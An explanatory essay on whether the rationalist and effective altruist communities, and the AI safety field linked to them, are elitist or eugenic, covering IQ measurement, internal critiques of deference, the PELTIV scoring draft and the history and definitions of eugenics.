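# Rationalism, effective altruism and the charges of elitism and eugenics

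## The communities and the five claims made against them

The rationalist community and effective altruism are overlapping movements that formed between about 2005 and 2012, largely online and around Oxford and San Francisco. People in both have long worried about what highly capable AI could do to humanity, and their work gave rise to part of the field of AI safety, which studies how to prevent severe harm from such systems. Critics charge that the two movements prize intelligence in a way that leads to elitism and eugenic thinking. Because people from these movements now advise governments and work at the leading AI companies, critics have extended the charge to AI safety.

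### Four movements and a research field

Rationalists are people who try to reason better by studying how reasoning goes wrong. They have little to do with the seventeenth-century philosophers of the same name. The community gathered around LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009, and Slate Star Codex, a blog that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander began in 2013 and now continues as Astral Codex Ten. Members discuss probability theory and cognitive biases (the regular errors that psychologists find in human judgement) and apply what they learn to anything from nutrition to the future of AI.

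Effective altruism, or EA, uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit*. *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction on the movement's own forum, gives a typical EA argument. Governments of rich countries will often spend over $1 million to save one life, while insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, so a donor who wants to save lives, near or far, should buy nets.

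Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. It rests on three premises: people who will live thousands of years from now count as much as people alive today; there could be vastly more of them than there are people today, unless a catastrophe intervenes; and some present actions may predictably change how their lives go. Anyone who accepts all three has reason to care a great deal about anything that could end humanity, including AI. Many effective altruists do not accept them, and the Centre for Effective Altruism says that effective altruism is not the same as longtermism or rationalism.

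Transhumanism is older than the other three. Transhumanists hold that people should be free, or encouraged, to use technology such as drugs, implants or genetic modification to greatly enhance human abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, is the clearest link between this view and AI safety.

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with a small part of a gift of more than £70 million to the university from James Martin, a writer on computing. Martin had heard Bostrom talk about transhumanism and existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects), and was "blown away", as one of the institute's veterans recalls in *the misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom. By its own account, the institute helped start longtermism, effective altruism and AI alignment, the work of getting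 AI systems to act on human values and intentions. Its list of key papers shows why critics see a single programme. Bostrom, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong wrote a 2013 paper modelling a race between AI developers, and Shulman and Bostrom wrote a 2014 paper on choosing embryos for cognitive ability. The critics are therefore right that some of the same people worked on both subjects, but this doesn't settle whether the subjects share any values.

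LessWrong was a second route into the field. The forum grew from the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who had argued since the early 2000s that a superhuman AI would be dangerous unless its makers solved hard problems first. The team that runs LessWrong says its main motive is to make powerful AI turn out well. It has also connected the site to the Alignment Forum, where researchers post technical work.

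Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Scribner also cites *Time* magazine's finding that early staff and funders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had deep ties to EA. The extent of such ties is disputed. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who is now one of the movement's harshest critics, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Torres (2026, *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*) bases this judgement partly on the early involvement in EA of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Scribner notes that neither Dario Amodei nor the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

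Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, call ideas from EA, longtermism and the study of existential risk "foundational" to AI safety. That seems right about the field's origins, but it is a weaker guide to who works in it today. *Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, found that safety research rose from 0.5% of the papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Based on the paper's totals, that is a rise from about 35 papers a year to about 1,300, and it would be surprising if most of the new authors had come through LessWrong or an EA student group.

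Effective altruism also extends beyond AI safety. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, acknowledges that AI safety now gets more emphasis than any other cause but says "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He points to the movement's funding, and the centre's figures support him for 2012 to 2023, when more than 60% of grant dollars from EA-associated organisations went to global health and development.

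### What an IQ score means

Most of the charge concerns intelligence, which in practice means IQ. An IQ test is a set of short mental tasks, such as defining words, completing visual patterns, repeating strings of digits backwards and matching symbols against the clock. The publisher gives the test to a large sample of people of each age, then converts the raw results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. A score therefore shows a person's position relative to others of the same age. About 68% of people score between 85 and 115, and about one in 44 scores above 130. The scale has no true zero, so a score of 120 does not mean that someone is 20% more intelligent than a person who scores 100.

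Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, describes Nucleus Genomics, a company that scores embryos from fertility treatment on IQ and other traits and says it can detect a 14-point difference among one couple's embryos. Fourteen points is a little under one standard deviation. If the gap were real and the prediction exact, which are both large assumptions, it would separate an average child from one who outscores about 82% of children.

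Scores also include measurement error. A test's reliability measures its consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, and a good full battery has a reliability of about 0.96. With a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of a single score is 15 × √(1 − 0.96), or 3 points, so a measured 110 is compatible with a true score of roughly 104 to 116.

IQ tests became famous because people who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the others, and because the total score predicts things outside the testing room. Its correlation with school grades is usually somewhere near 0.5, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with job performance is lower, though researchers still argue about how much lower. A correlation of 0.5 is high by the standards of psychology, but it means IQ accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in grades (0.5 squared). If a pupil is two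 standard deviations above average in IQ, the best guess is that their grades will be one standard deviation above average, but the spread of likely results around that guess is still 87% as wide as the spread among all pupils. This makes IQ useful for comparing the averages of large groups of pupils, but close to useless for deciding which of two people has the better argument.

The tests do not measure honesty, persistence, originality, practical judgement or knowledge of any particular field, and they are not designed to measure a person's worth. Schooling, illness, familiarity with the language of the test and genes can all affect a score, and the score alone does not show which of them did. Heritability, the figure people most often quote about the genetic part, describes variation within a population, not how much of any one person's score comes from genes.

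### Five claims inside one charge

Critics usually combine these accusations. The opening of Jacobin's *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century* (2023) goes from "elite arrogance" and billionaire money to "often racist intellectual defenses of inequality" within two sentences. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres argues that longtermism shares the racist, xenophobic, classist and ableist attitudes that drove eugenics in the twentieth century. All of the accusations may well be true of someone, but they require different evidence, and critics tend to use evidence for one to support another.

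The charge contains five claims: (1) the communities rank people by intelligence; (2) leading members favour raising intelligence by influencing who is born; (3) some members hold, or tolerate, the view that racial groups differ genetically in intelligence; (4) the movements descend from eugenics (the effort to improve a population's inherited traits) and keep its attitudes; and (5) the project of building or controlling AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks) reflects the same values.

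The 2014 embryo paper shows that evidence for one of these claims need not support another. A reader could take it as good evidence that two prominent people want parents to be able to select for intelligence, and still find nothing about race in that position. This kind of selection compares embryos with the same two parents. Differences between possible siblings don't explain why the averages of two populations differ, or show whether genes have anything to do with it.

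Evidence on whether the communities rank people by intelligence has to come from their conduct, that is, whom they admit, hire, fund and listen to, and what members say about people they consider less clever. Ranking people by ability, as an orchestra ranks its violinists, is also different from thinking that those ranked lower count for less as human beings. EA's stated principles point away from ranking people's worth, since *What is effective altruism?* asks its readers to give everyone's interests equal weight, but stated principles don't prove practice. Both sides like to cite demographic figures, which settle little because they don't show what members think of everyone else. In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini and Beatrice Nolan (2026) report a 2024 survey of the movement in which 75% of respondents were white, 68.8% male and about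 70% left-leaning, though many university departments would return similar numbers. The article remarks that such a highly educated group is easy to caricature as elitist.

For the claim about who is born, the best evidence is what leading members have published, signed or funded. Because the claim is about what they "favour", it matters whether they estimated how many IQ points embryo selection might add, recommended that parents be free to choose it, or recommended that a state make them use it. A fair test also has to define "leading", since both movements are so loosely organised that a determined critic can find a member who has said almost anything.

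The claim about race contains two accusations. To show that a person holds the view, a critic needs that person's own words, with the date and surrounding text, and to show how common the view is, the critic needs a survey. To show that a community tolerates the view, the critic needs a record of decisions by moderators, editors and conference organisers, including the times they turned someone away. Whether the view is correct is a separate question for genetics and psychology.

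The claim that these communities descend from eugenics is historical, so it needs evidence of who read, taught, funded or recruited whom. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Torres make the fullest case for it under the acronym TESCREAL, which covers the four movements above and three related ones. Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, makes the narrower argument that EA is a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", through which leaders and funders present a transhumanist programme as the natural extension of global aid. Even if this is right, it links EA only to transhumanism. A critic would still have to link transhumanism to eugenics and then show that the old attitudes survive in people now alive, and any of these three claims could be false even if the other two were true.

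The claim about AGI is the hardest to pin down, because the values behind a technical project are not obvious. Silva adopts Gebru and Torres's view that AI safety has eugenic roots and examines what safety researchers study. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none makes it central; 11% mention harms that affect society directly, against 78% of papers in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The gap is striking, but some of it comes from the method. A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper in exactly one class, and the definition of the ethics class includes discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias therefore counts as ethics almost automatically. The result is decent evidence that safety researchers leave race to others, but it cannot show that they do so because of something they inherited from eugenics.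 A critic would have to establish that from the definitions of intelligence that AI researchers use and the reasons they give for their priorities.

Some recent hostility to EA is unrelated to these claims. In September 2026, Trump administration officials began attacking the movement by name. Scribner quotes Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, calling the ideology behind it "pretty dystopian". The officials complain that fear of AI will bring regulation and let China get ahead. They have very little in common with Gebru and Torres beyond their opposition to EA.

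### Outline of dates

- **1996:** Bostrom, then a student, sends an email about race and intelligence to a transhumanist mailing list.
- **2002:** Bostrom publishes a paper on existential risks.
- **2005:** The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford.
- **2009:** LessWrong and Giving What We Can start.
- **2011:** The name "effective altruism" comes into use.
- **2013:** Alexander starts Slate Star Codex.
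- **2014:** Shulman and Bostrom publish their paper on embryo selection; Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appears.
- **2017:** Open Philanthropy makes its grant to OpenAI.
- **February 2021:** *The New York Times* publishes an article on Slate Star Codex.
- **November 2022:** FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapses.
- **January 2023:** Bostrom posts the 1996 email together with an apology.
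- **April 2024:** Gebru and Torres publish their TESCREAL paper; the Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- **June 2024:** A dispute breaks out over speakers at Manifest, a forecasting conference in Berkeley.
- **September 2026:** Trump administration officials attack EA by name.
- **November 2026:** Silva and Oduro's count of safety papers appears; Komando reports on IQ scores for embryos.

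## Whether these communities rank people by intelligence

Effective altruists and rationalists rank people by intelligence in some settings, as almost every profession that is hard to enter does. Whether this is elitist depends on what they do with the ranking. Critics use "elitism" to mean three different things, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Three kinds of elitism

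*Selection by ability* means choosing able people for hard jobs, such as finding a good mathematician to check a proof. The judgement covers one task, and experience can show it to be wrong if the people selected do no better than those turned away would have.

*Deference to cleverness* means believing people because they seem clever, whether or not they know the subject. An example is a patient who gives special weight to a cardiologist's opinions on monetary policy. Trusting the cardiologist about heart disease is different, because that trust is based on training and a record of treated patients.

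Neither selection nor deference implies *unequal worth*, the view that cleverer people's suffering or wishes should count for more than other people's.

There is little evidence that effective altruists believe some people are worth more than others. Their stated principles reject the idea, although the principle that all people count equally was disputed inside the movement in January 2023, after Bostrom's email came to light. Their spending on global health is also evidence against it, since people who thought intelligent lives were worth more would be unlikely to buy bednets for strangers' children. But the spending is almost no evidence about deference, because a movement can give generously to the world's poorest people while a few admired thinkers decide how.

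### Cremer's account

Carla Zoe Cremer, an insider, made the fullest case about deference in a long post for the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, based on what she had seen between 2015 and 2020. *The good delusion* (2022), a magazine article on the movement, reports that the German weekly *Stern* had featured her in 2017, before she wrote the post, as a 22-year-old who had gone from selling fair-trade coffee for charity to effective altruism.

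Cremer argues that people who want to do the most good with every pound prefer colleagues who already agree with them, because agreement saves time. Effective altruists call such colleagues "value-aligned", a term she could not find a concise public definition for. This preference alone would make the group fairly uniform, and she argues that the movement's attitude to intelligence makes it even more uniform.

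Cremer writes that members prize intelligence. They introduce one another as smart more often than people elsewhere do, their surveys have sometimes asked for IQ scores, and they think the most important jobs, such as technical AI safety research, need the cleverest people. A few figures acquire a reputation for intimidating intelligence, and she names a dozen, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, MacAskill and Alexander, adding that she knows of no record of their IQs. She writes that members trust these figures most, other effective altruists somewhat less, and the average academic expert least.

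Deferring to someone wiser counts as humility, so members who drop their own opinion for a leader's can feel that they are reasoning well. When a member thinks a leader's decision is wrong, onlookers cannot easily tell whether it is wrong or the member has failed to understand it. A member who raises a basic objection therefore risks looking slow. Small objections are safer and even bring credit, so leaders hear plenty of them and everyone concludes that criticism is working. Leaders also decide whom to hire and fund, and they choose people who think as they do. Cremer feared that the movement would in this way lose the ability to notice its own large mistakes.

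She acknowledged that she could prove little of this, writing that evidence about a culture would always be "sparse and inconclusive". She was describing tendencies, did not know how often they occurred, and granted that hierarchy and deference are common in other groups and often useful. Her firmest numbers came from surveys of moral views. In 2019, 81% of effective altruists leaned towards consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong, against 23% of philosophers in a separate survey. She allowed that consequentialism might be correct. A more likely explanation for the gap is that a movement for producing good outcomes attracts consequentialists, in which case their agreement would not require deference.

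Some of her evidence of reverence is weak. She cited people who told MacAskill in an online question session that they were longtime fans, but a reader replied that this was ordinary politeness. She also cited Yudkowsky's essays about his own intelligence, but one of them is about a thinker he placed on a level above his own. That essay is poor evidence of vanity, though it shows a habit of sorting thinkers into levels.

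### The PELTIV draft

Cremer provided stronger evidence in January 2023. Her Vox article *How effective altruists ignored risk* describes a draft document leaked to her in 2019 from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of the centre's leaders were testing a score called PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". Staff were to score attendees at EA conferences and share the list with 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, so that both organisations could spot people likely to become highly dedicated. The draft used real people as test cases, some of whom Cremer knew.

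The draft scored candidates on several dimensions, including IQ, integrity, strategic judgement, conscientiousness and value-alignment. Candidates earned points for IQ only above 120, a score that about 9% of people exceed, and a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points. The draft also scored candidates on the kind of work they did. Those working on global poverty or climate change scored low, while those working on AI or directly for EA organisations scored highest. It equated 13 points with 1,000 "pledge equivalents", or 3 million "aligned dollars", which makes one point worth about $230,000.

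Cremer notes that this was a draft, and one of its tables was titled "crappy uncalibrated talent table". When she confronted the person who had started the scheme, he said the centre had dropped it. He agreed that the community should know about the experiment, but Cremer says nobody ever told them.

On the forum, one reader pointed out that most charities keep a database of supporters and estimate how much each might give. That is a reasonable defence of the dollar figures, but charities do not usually record their supporters' IQs. Others asked how staff would have measured IQ at a conference, and Cremer's description mentions no test. A guess made after a short conversation is much less precise than a full test battery, which has a standard error of three points.

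As the word "instrumental" in its name suggests, the score estimated how useful someone would be to the movement's aims. That made it a crude form of selection by ability, but not a ranking of moral worth. Somebody at the centre of the movement had tried ranking people the way effective altruists already ranked charities. As MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) puts it, for them "a good cause is not good enough", and only the best should get funding. Anyone who found their own name beside a low number could understandably have read it as a judgement of their worth. The draft doesn't show that anybody lost a job or a grant because of a low score.

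### "Doing EA Better" and the single scale

The same month, about ten effective altruists published "Doing EA Better", a critique of more than 20,000 words, under the collective name ConcernedEAs. They wrote anonymously because they feared for their careers and funding. They said they had reached most of their criticisms separately before comparing notes. This gives Cremer some support, although they had also read and quoted her work.

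Their main addition was the argument that much of the movement treats intelligence as a single quantity that people have more or less of. On that assumption, a group gains little from having different kinds of minds, and it seems natural to trust whoever is most intelligent. In *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, an extract from the critique, ConcernedEAs (2023) asked members to judge several things separately when they assess a person: suitability for the role, expertise in the subject, apparent intelligence, agreement with the movement's usual views, seniority, and wealth or power.

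One commenter, who had worked as a researcher at an EA organisation, replied that psychology supports treating intelligence as something close to a single quantity. Psychologists call this quantity *g*, the general factor common to scores on different mental tests. The commenter said it accounts for 40–50% of the variation in performance on any one mental task. ConcernedEAs answered that correlated abilities can't be reduced to one number, and that being clever doesn't entitle anyone to deference on every topic.

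A share of 40–50% corresponds to a correlation of between 0.63 and 0.71, which is far too high to dismiss general intelligence as a fiction. But it also leaves half or more of the differences on a task to narrower abilities, practice and luck. The tasks are mental tests designed to need little specialist knowledge, so they don't cover how a crypto exchange hides its losses or how an epidemic spreads through a city. The commenter was right about the tests, but that does very little to justify deferring to an admired person on a subject they have never studied.

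### From prizing intelligence to bad judgement

Put as an argument, the case that Cremer and ConcernedEAs make has four premises:

1. Members value intelligence more than it deserves.
2. They therefore defer to people who seem clever, even on subjects those people do not know.
3. Disagreement makes a member look slow, so serious criticism stops reaching the people in charge.
4. People in charge who hear no serious criticism make worse decisions.

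Nobody in the dispute denies that ability matters in research. 80,000 Hours once said in an article, *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success*, that general mental ability explains between 30% and 70% of the variation in work performance. Psychologists disagree about how to calculate such figures. Employers often hire high scorers, so the workers researchers can study differ less in ability than the applicants did, which makes ability look less important than it is. Researchers can correct for this effect, called range restriction, by adjusting the correlation between ability and performance upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued in 2022 that the correction is seldom justified. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* defends the correction on the ground that employers have long used ability tests to select staff.

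Range restriction makes IQ less useful for ranking people within a group already selected for high IQ. Suppose that IQ correlates at 0.5 with the quality of people's work in the whole population, and that everyone at a research institute scores above 120. Inside the institute the correlation falls to about 0.23, and IQ accounts for only about 5% of the variance in the quality of colleagues' work. It can therefore be sensible for the institute to hire for ability even though ranking its staff by IQ would be nearly useless.

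In *Against the “smarts fetish”*, Magnus Vinding (2022) accepts that intelligence matters greatly but argues that effective altruists overemphasise it, like someone who takes plenty of vitamin C and neglects other vitamins. He added in the discussion that other useful traits are easier to improve. Readers fairly complained that he had given no evidence that members overrate intelligence. One forum member provided some evidence by estimating the correlation between intelligence and impact among highly engaged effective altruists at about 0.55. If those people all have IQs above 120, the correlation in the whole population would have to be about 0.85, slightly above the top of the range in the 80,000 Hours article. The estimate does look too high, though it is one person's guess and the group's scores may vary more than that.

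Other demanding fields are just as selective. Mathematics departments and trading firms reject nearly all applicants, and few people take this as a sign that their judgement is failing. EA organisations also rely on long work trials, by one forum member's account, and a trial tests the job itself, so apparent cleverness should count for less. Recruitment at universities can be less open. Cremer recalls in Vox that in 2018, during the last year of her biology degree, a senior effective altruist suggested that she trade cryptocurrency for the movement's causes. She flew to Oxford to meet Sam Bankman-Fried, and a central figure in the movement had handpicked all the interviewees. Handpicking favours people the picker already knows, a bias that an IQ test would have avoided.

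Deference is harder to defend than selection, although it can be rational for each person who defers. If a leader answers yes-or-no questions correctly 75% of the time and eleven members each manage 65%, any one member does better by copying the leader. But if all eleven judge independently and take a majority vote, they are right about 85% of the time, ten percentage points more than if they all copied the leader.

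The answer changes with how much the members know. If each is right only 55% of the time, their vote is right 63% of the time and they should all copy the leader. Most effective altruists may well be in that position on a technical problem in AI safety. The vote also works only if people make their mistakes independently, and eleven people who read the same few blogs will tend to make the same ones. The most doubtful assumption is that the leader is right 75% of the time. Cremer complains that members infer such a figure from how clever someone seems and never check it.

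Her point about looking slow doesn't require anyone to be vain or malicious. If members believe that a leader is wrong about one decision in ten, they might expect half the listeners to notice and object when the leader is wrong, and a fifth to misunderstand and object when the leader is right. Only about 22% of objections would then be sound, so people who object should expect others to think they have missed the point. If members believed the leader was wrong four times in ten, more than 60% of objections would be sound. A high reputation is enough to discourage people from objecting, and their silence helps to preserve the reputation.

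However, effective altruists reward criticism more openly than most movements do. They have run a contest with prizes for the best critiques of EA. By Cremer's count, they left 253 comments on a paper in which she and Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher, criticised the methods of existential-risk research. The commenter who defended *g* recalled that Leopold Aschenbrenner had been rewarded as a teenager for criticising EA views on economic growth.

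ConcernedEAs replied that the movement welcomes technical corrections but resists criticism of its leaders, funders or basic methods. Their best example is an entry to the contest that warned about conflicts of interest and about money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym, and it won nothing. They also objected to the forum's voting system, in which some users' votes counted 10 or even 16 times as much as a newcomer's. Two strong votes against a comment could leave it with a negative score even if thirteen people approved of it.

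These serious criticisms reached people at the top of effective altruism but failed to persuade them, which suggests that the third premise is partly wrong. Cremer spent an hour in MacAskill's office arguing for reforms such as protection for whistleblowers and democratic control of some grants. MacAskill told her that leaders' opinions were quite diverse, and she says that none of her suggestions was adopted. A former grant-maker who claimed to belong to the "social cluster of powerful EAs" replied publicly to "Doing EA Better" that the people able to make such changes had not made them, probably because the proposals weren't very good. The grant-maker had been thinking about these arguments for years and found them weak.

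Criticism that never reached the leaders is harder to document, and in the first-hand accounts money comes up more often than shame. One person wrote to Cremer that someone had "decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded". Others urged her and Kemp not to publish, for fear that their institutions would lose EA donations. The commenter who cited Aschenbrenner had seen no evidence that the paper was received as its authors described, and outsiders can't check private messages. Cremer does mention a "fear of sounding stupid" among younger members. But if a few funders pay for most of the work in a field, people will hesitate to criticise them whether or not they seem clever.

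The collapse of Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX is usually cited as proof that missing criticism led to bad decisions, but experienced investors such as Sequoia, SoftBank and Temasek had billions at stake and also missed the fraud. Prominent effective altruists, however, had known and mentored Bankman-Fried for years, and had better chances than any investor to hear warnings about him. Cremer blames them for lacking arrangements, such as audits or rewards for whistleblowers, that would have made the mistake survivable, rather than for misjudging him. His intelligence may not have been the main reason they trusted him. ConcernedEAs noted that 80,000 Hours had interviewed him for three and a half hours on subjects from AI safety to theories of history, when his one distinction was having made a great deal of money.

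### A funder's choice

Suppose a foundation has $500,000 for a study of how a huge volcanic eruption would affect the world's food supply. One applicant is renowned in the movement for essays on catastrophic risk but has written nothing on agriculture. The other is a crop scientist who has worked on harvest failures for fifteen years and is unknown to everyone at the foundation.

A funder selecting by ability asks who will do this study better. General ability counts, and the thinker may have more of it. But both applicants are probably well above average, so their difference in IQ predicts little, while the scientist knows far more about crops. The scientist should get the grant unless the proposal is poor. ConcernedEAs similarly recommend that organisations prefer subject experts for research posts above junior level, even over a prominent effective altruist.

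Both proposals will contain a passage that the funder cannot follow. If the funder assumes that the thinker's passage is deep and the scientist's is muddled, the funder is deferring to the thinker's reputation. The funder can test for this at little expense by giving some reviewers the proposals without names and a list of what each applicant has done on the subject, then comparing their scores with those of reviewers who know the names.

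There is some case for funding the thinker, because specialists can be slow to ask which problem matters most, and outsiders sometimes see what specialists have missed. GiveWell, the charity evaluator closest to the movement, found cheap ways of saving lives that much larger aid organisations had not fully funded. A foundation might therefore pay the thinker for a month's work on which questions the study should answer, and pay the scientist to answer them.

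In 2005, research on the risks of superhuman AI had no experts yet, so a funder had hardly anyone to support except a few clever generalists, and backing them was a reasonable bet. Some of the movement's trust in general cleverness may date from that time. That trust is harder to justify now that AI safety has a large research literature, because a funder can look up what each applicant has found.

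## What counts as eugenics

Eugenicists ranked people to change who would be born, whereas employers and funders rank people to choose among them. Today "eugenics" can refer to a state sterilising people against their will or to a couple choosing among their own embryos, and philosophers disagree about whether it should cover both. Two of the charges against rationalists and effective altruists depend on the answer: that leading members favour influencing who is born, and that their movements descend from eugenics.

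### From Galton to the sterilisation laws

Francis Galton, an English scientist and cousin of Charles Darwin, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 from Greek roots meaning "good" and "birth". *Looking into the shadow* (Cavaliere, 2018) quotes his definition of it as "the science of improving stock", by "judicious mating" and by anything else that helps "the more suitable races or strains of blood" to prevail over the rest. Galton's idea therefore included a ranking of groups from the beginning.

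Positive eugenics meant encouraging people with traits such as health, intelligence and good character to have children together. At American county fairs, families competed for prizes much as livestock did, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014). Negative eugenics meant discouraging or preventing people with unwanted traits from having children. Galton wrote in 1908 that the "first object is to check the birth-rate of the Unfit". Wilson quotes this line in *Eugenics Undefended* (2019) to argue against gentler accounts of the subject.

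Eugenicists came from across the political spectrum. Cavaliere mentions feminists who wanted access to contraception, as well as socialists, liberal democrats, conservatives and racists. Many eugenicists in Latin America believed that parents pass on traits acquired during life, so they campaigned for better living conditions.

Eugenicists in the United States won sterilisation laws. Indiana passed the first in 1907, according to *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah*, and California followed in 1909. *Racialization and Reproduction* (Kaniecki, Novak and colleagues, 2023) puts the national total at about 60,000 coercive sterilisations in 32 states, a third of them in California. California's law let the head of a state institution authorise the operation for any inmate, and many institutions would not release people without it. The most common label was "feebleminded", which covered IQ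 scores from 20 to 80. Doctors typically based it on a mental test. On today's scale, about one person in eleven scores below 80.

Such laws applied to categories of disability and did not mention race. Yet from 1920 to 1945 Californian institutions recommended Asian-born women for sterilisation at about twice the rate of US-born women. For Asian-born men, Kaniecki and colleagues found no significant difference over the whole period, although the rate was about 30% higher before 1933.

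In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization law in *Buck v. Bell*. Justice Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," referring to Carrie Buck, her mother and her daughter. Wilson cites the historian Paul Lombardo's finding that very probably none of the three was mentally deficient. A member of Buck's foster family had raped her, and the family had her committed to an institution to avoid embarrassment.

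German scientists and policymakers visited the United States to study its eugenic methods. In 1933 the Nazi government passed its own sterilisation law, under which "genetic health courts" ordered the operations. The regime also banned marriages between certain groups, killed patients in institutions as "lives unworthy of life" and murdered about six million Jews, all in the name of the nation's health.

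After the war the word "eugenics" became an embarrassment, and the American Eugenics Society renamed itself the Society for the Study of Social Biology. But sterilisations continued for decades. Alberta kept its sterilisation law until 1972, and California sterilised people under eugenics laws until 1979. *Controlling Reproduction and Disrupting Family Formation* describes an investigation which found that doctors sterilised at least 144 women in Californian prisons without proper consent between 2005 and 2012. One prison doctor called the cost small "compared to what you save in welfare".

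California has since offered compensation to survivors. In *California Launches Program to Compensate Survivors of State-Sponsored Sterilization* (2021), the governor's office estimated that at least 600 were alive and eligible. The California Victim Compensation Board (2024) received 574 applications, approved 122 and paid out $4.27 million, or $35,000 per approved applicant.

### Wide, narrow and liberal

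Under the *wide* definition, eugenics is any attempt to influence the inherited traits of future people. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, whom Cavaliere quotes, includes "any decisions, including parental decisions, about what sort of child will be born". Veit, Anomaly and colleagues (2021), in *Can ‘eugenics’ be defended?*, point out that this covers common practices. Many societies forbid cousin marriage partly because of the risk to children, and most pregnant women in the West accept tests for genetic disorders. They conclude that anyone who thinks prenatal testing is justifiable is a eugenicist.

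Robert Wilson, a philosopher who has worked with survivors of sterilisation in Alberta, thinks this definition leaves out most of what eugenicists did. He compares it to defining utilitarianism as the view that we should make people happy. *Eugenics offended* (Wilson, 2021) describes eugenics as ideas, practices, policies and laws that aim to improve human beings over generations by shifting the balance of desirable and undesirable traits in a population. Eugenics in this sense need not be coercive, but its aim must extend beyond one's own child.

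Wilson also rejects the conclusion about prenatal testing. A woman may want a test for her own health, and someone may choose a sperm donor to preserve a trait that others look down on. He is right, and a simpler reason to reject the conclusion is that thinking people should be free to do something doesn't commit anyone to sharing their purpose, just as someone can support legal divorce without wanting anybody to divorce.

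Under the *narrow* definition, an attempt to improve a population's inherited traits is eugenics only if it coerces people or ranks some groups as inferior stock. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* describes the coercive kind as the typical modern sense of the word, especially where a state is involved. The ranking condition comes from critics who think coercion was not the main evil. Cavaliere finds that defenders and opponents of reproductive technology both condemn the old eugenics, but for different reasons. Defenders stress force and the sacrifice of individuals to the population, while opponents stress contempt for disabled people and minorities, which could survive without force.

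*Liberal eugenics* means genetic selection or alteration by parents' free choice. It fits the wide definition of eugenics but not the coercive half of the narrow one. Agar (1998), the philosopher most closely associated with the idea, distinguishes it by the state's neutrality: parents learn what is possible and choose by their own values, while the government takes no view of what a better child would be. But in his 2004 book he argued that parents should not engineer a child to be deaf, since this would close off too many possible lives. He also rejected engineering lighter skin to protect children from racism, because it would strengthen the prejudice.

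Julian Savulescu, another philosopher, went further in 2001 with a principle he called procreative beneficence. Under this principle, parents who can choose among possible children should pick the one likely to have the best life, based on the information they have. The duty applies to traits such as intelligence and memory as well as to disease, whenever these affect how well a life goes. It is an odd duty because parents do not owe it to any particular child. If they implant one embryo instead of another, the second is no better off, and the first would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and Savulescu answers that the parents make the world better without making any one person better off.

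Savulescu says the state should not enforce this duty, though it may encourage parents, much as it campaigns against smoking. That is hard to reconcile with Agar's neutral state, since a government cannot run such a campaign without deciding which children are better. Savulescu's critics also doubt that anyone can rank whole lives in advance. Savulescu and Guy Kahane reply that parents make such comparisons whenever they choose a school. But a parent choosing a school compares two futures for one child, and ordinary morality does not require anyone to choose between two children because one will have a better life.

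Agar has had second thoughts about his earlier advocacy. Wilson reports that in 2021 Agar called it "philosophical shit-stirring", in an essay that his website describes as "a bit of a mea culpa". Agar was also one of Veit's co-authors that year.

### Five cases

The definitions agree on very little. In this table, "population aim" refers to Wilson's definition, and the cash payment comes from a government that expects graduates' children to inherit their parents' ability.

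| Case | Wide | Population aim | Liberal eugenics | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sterilisation of "feebleminded" people | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cash for graduates to have children | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by ranking |
| Prenatal screening for Down's syndrome | Yes | Depends on the aim | Yes, if parents choose freely | Disputed |
| Embryo screening for a fatal disease | Yes | Depends on the aim | Yes | No |
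| Embryo screening for predicted IQ | Yes | Depends on the aim | Yes | Only if it relies on ranking groups |

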